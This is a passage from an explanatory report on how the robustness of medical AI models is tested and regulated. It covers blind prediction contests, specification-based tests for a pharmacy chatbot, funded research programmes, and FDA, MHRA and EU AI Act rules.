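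The 2020 contest established much less about how proteins bind drugs, and the co-folding models described earlier still have trouble predicting binding in unfamiliar cases. A new protein can also closely resemble a published one, so the organisers have to report results by difficulty. Such contests also need steady funding, and in August 2025 *Science* reported that CASP's grant from the US National Institutes of Health was running out.

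Other fields can copy CASP if the right answer will be known soon, everyone accepts it and nobody can find it in the meantime. Drug discovery meets these conditions if somebody pays for the experiments. In CACHE, a contest for finding new ligands, teams choose compounds and an independent laboratory tests them. The first target was a part of LRRK2 (a protein linked to Parkinson's disease) with no known ligand. The 23 teams proposed 1,955 compounds, of which 73 (3.7%) passed the first binding test. After a second round and further checks, seven distinct families of compounds remained, all weak binders. Most papers on virtual screening report better results than this, but the CACHE result is more useful to a chemist with a new target.

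The Virtual Cell Challenge also withheld its answers, but this prevents only one kind of inflated result, and teams could still exploit the scoring metric and look up related experiments.

Patient privacy makes it difficult to send medical data to competing teams, so organisers can ask the teams to submit their models instead. The Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge did this for breast screening. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter et al., 2020) reports that the best model had an AUC of 0.858 on American mammograms and 0.903 on Swedish ones from a separate population. At the radiologists' sensitivity, its specificity was 66.2% in the American data, compared with 90.5% for the radiologists. The models are now old, but the contest showed at the time that none of the entries could replace a radiologist.

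A hospital's own trial run, in which nobody acts on the model's output, is a small version of such a contest. It works well for predicting admissions but less well for sepsis, because hospitals disagree about which patients have it. When a hospital tests a language model by sending questions to the developer's computers, those questions may no longer be secret. This is a problem even for MedHELM's private datasets.

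### Tests written from a specification

Blind tests measure accuracy on whatever cases turn up. A hospital may also want to know how a model performs in particular situations it expects. Xian and colleagues propose that developers first list these situations in a robustness specification and then build the tests from it.

Their review suggests that current practice is far from this. Some of the biomedical foundation models they examined had no robustness tests at all. Only 9.8% had been tested on data from external sites, and only 5.9% on data that differed from the training data in a known way.

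Researchers often test robustness against any small change to the input, such as altering up to five letters in a question. This makes the mathematics easier, but it includes many changes no patient would make and misses realistic errors such as forgetting to mention a drug. Xian and colleagues propose starting with realistic problems. One of their examples is a chatbot that helps patients request non-prescription medicines. The first column below comes from their specification, and the second gives one possible test for each item.

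| Situation | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 turns of conversation | Mention an allergy in the first message and ask for the drug in the twelfth |
| Missing information about the patient | Leave out a child's age. The chatbot should ask for it or refuse |
| Drug combinations and dosage limits | Ask for two products that both contain paracetamol |
| Limited authority to prescribe | Ask for an antibiotic. The chatbot should refuse |
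| Paraphrases and typing errors | Ask the same question in ten ways and compare the answers |
| Drugs that don't exist | Ask for a dose of an invented drug |

The specification doesn't say how often the chatbot may fail, so somebody has to set a maximum failure rate and decide how many tests are needed to check it. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3 ÷ n. A chatbot that passes 300 tests without an error could still fail 1% of the time. At that rate, if 10,000 patients a day asked such questions, there would be about 100 failures a day. This upper limit assumes that the test questions resemble those patients ask.

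A specification also covers only the problems its writers thought of. The pharmacy example doesn't include hidden instructions or a supplier that wants to sell more of a product. A hospital can see these omissions by reading the specification, but it couldn't see them from a claim that the chatbot is "robust". The proposal is a short commentary, not an experiment, so it doesn't show that models tested this way cause fewer errors.

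### Funded programmes

ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, announced a programme called PRECISE-AI in 2024. It aims to produce software that detects when a clinical model no longer suits the patients it is used on, finds the cause and corrects the model automatically.

ARPA-H is right to target declining accuracy, since it does occur and few hospitals have staff to watch for it. Automatic correction is the risky part, because doctors' responses to a model's alerts can make the hospital's records misleading, as in the earlier example with 30 prevented illnesses. A recovery in AUC would not be enough to show that the corrections help, so ARPA-H would also need a trial with patients.

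The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) began in September 2022 as a three-year network of universities, institutes and companies, with more than €7 million from the EU. Its topics include mathematical guarantees of robustness and ways to train models on private data, and health is one of its six areas of application. In 2025 it ran a contest in which some teams tried to generate artificial gene-activity data that were useful but private, and others attacked the results with membership inference. Such a contest gives better evidence of privacy than a developer's assurance because the attackers want to succeed, but a dataset that withstands it may still be vulnerable to later attacks.

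The National Academies' 2025 report sets out a research agenda for machine learning in systems where errors can injure people, but it doesn't fund that research. The philanthropic foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the study. The report concentrates on the gap between machine-learning research and safety engineering, and on robustness in systems where software controls machinery, so it applies more directly to a surgical robot than to a sepsis alert. The committee chose not to cover security or fully consider the people who use the systems, although many of the clinical failures described in earlier sections depend on how doctors respond.

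These programmes have mainly published goals, methods and benchmarks. Such work can take a decade to reach patients, so it would be unfair to call the programmes failures, but they aren't yet a reason to trust any particular model.

### American rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,200 medical tools that use AI, according to Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*. A company used to need a new application for any significant change to such a tool, which discouraged updates. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve changes in advance, and the agency published its final guidance for AI in December 2024. The company submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

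- **The changes.** For example, the company will retrain a model each year on images from new scanners.
- **The protocol.** It says what data the company will use, how it will retrain and test the model, and what result the new version must achieve.
- **The impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will control the risks.

If an update follows the plan, the company can release it without another application. How much this protects patients depends on the test in the protocol. If the only condition were that the AUC must not fall, the company could release a model whose probabilities had become badly wrong. Plans are also optional, and a company without one can leave a declining model as it is.

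In January 2025 the FDA published a draft framework for models used as evidence in drug development. A company would take seven steps:

1. State the question that the model should help to answer.
2. Define how the company will use the model.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible enough for that use.
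5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

In one of the FDA's examples, a company uses a model to decide which trial participants can safely go home after a dose of a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The risk is high because the decision relies on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone. If doctors also used a reliable blood test, the model would have less influence and the company would need less evidence for it. This is sensible, because the same error rate can be acceptable in one use and dangerous in another. The framework doesn't apply to drug discovery, so it leaves out most uses of co-folding models. Laboratory tests should catch many of those models' errors before a drug reaches a patient.

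Rules also don't cover every product that can fail. Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. Xian and colleagues note that HTI-1, a separate federal rule on health record software, requires companies to disclose information about predictive tools but has no detailed requirements for robustness. Handler reports that the FDA has signalled looser oversight for some kinds of decision-support software, which leaves more of the checking to developers and hospitals. The evidence on local testing suggests that many hospitals aren't ready to do that checking.

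### Britain's AI Airlock

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, started the AI Airlock in 2024, a scheme in which companies test new products under supervision while the regulator learns what evidence to demand. The pilot included only a handful of products, among them a tool that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines and a service that monitors other companies' models for declining accuracy. The MHRA chose seven more for a second phase in 2025.

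The regulator can use the scheme to find where its rules don't fit, such as in measuring invented facts in a language model's answers. The scheme can't show whether supervised products later cause fewer errors, because it includes so few products and has no comparison group. Companies that volunteer may also be more careful than those that don't.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the broadest of these rules. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) divides the article into eight requirements and finds that it covers a wider range of AI-specific risks than the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. These risks include data poisoning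 and feedback loops, in which a model's own outputs bias what it learns next.

These duties don't apply yet, so nobody can say whether they reduce failures. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage of patients, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Existing device law applies in the meantime.

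A more basic criticism is that the Act doesn't define robustness. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, point out that Article 15 sets no measures or thresholds and leaves those to technical standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. They were due in April 2025 but were delayed to 2026. The only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted by late 2025 was a general overview of methods for neural networks. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no medical model can do.

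Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies to show why the details matter. Both studies used neural networks to detect disease in images and measured the change in AUC.

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Tissue slides | Chest X-rays |
| What changed | Six kinds of deliberate attack | Patients from the United States instead of China |
| Defence or test | Training on attacked images | Testing on the other country's images |

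They argue that each test suits its purpose, because attacks are a plausible risk in digital pathology. But pathology models also have a well-documented problem with differences between hospitals, while evidence of real attacks is scarce. Because a vague rule lets a company choose the test, the company could pass all six attack tests, call its model robust and sell it to a hospital whose slides the model misreads.

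*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) translates Article 15 into practical checks. An assessor would look for stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, and trials in which engineers deliberately make parts of the system fail. However, a company can run a stress test or install a monitor and still have a model that performs badly.

Some vagueness in the Act is justified because it covers recruitment software and exam marking as well as cancer detection, and exact tests for all of them would soon be out of date. Tamponi and colleagues therefore want general standards supported by specific ones for each field, with a shared collection of tests that companies and regulators can update. A standard for mammography models could require that sensitivity fall by no more than two percentage points on any of the four most common makes of scanner, and specify how many cancers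 the test must include. A hospital could then check whether a company's model meets the standard.
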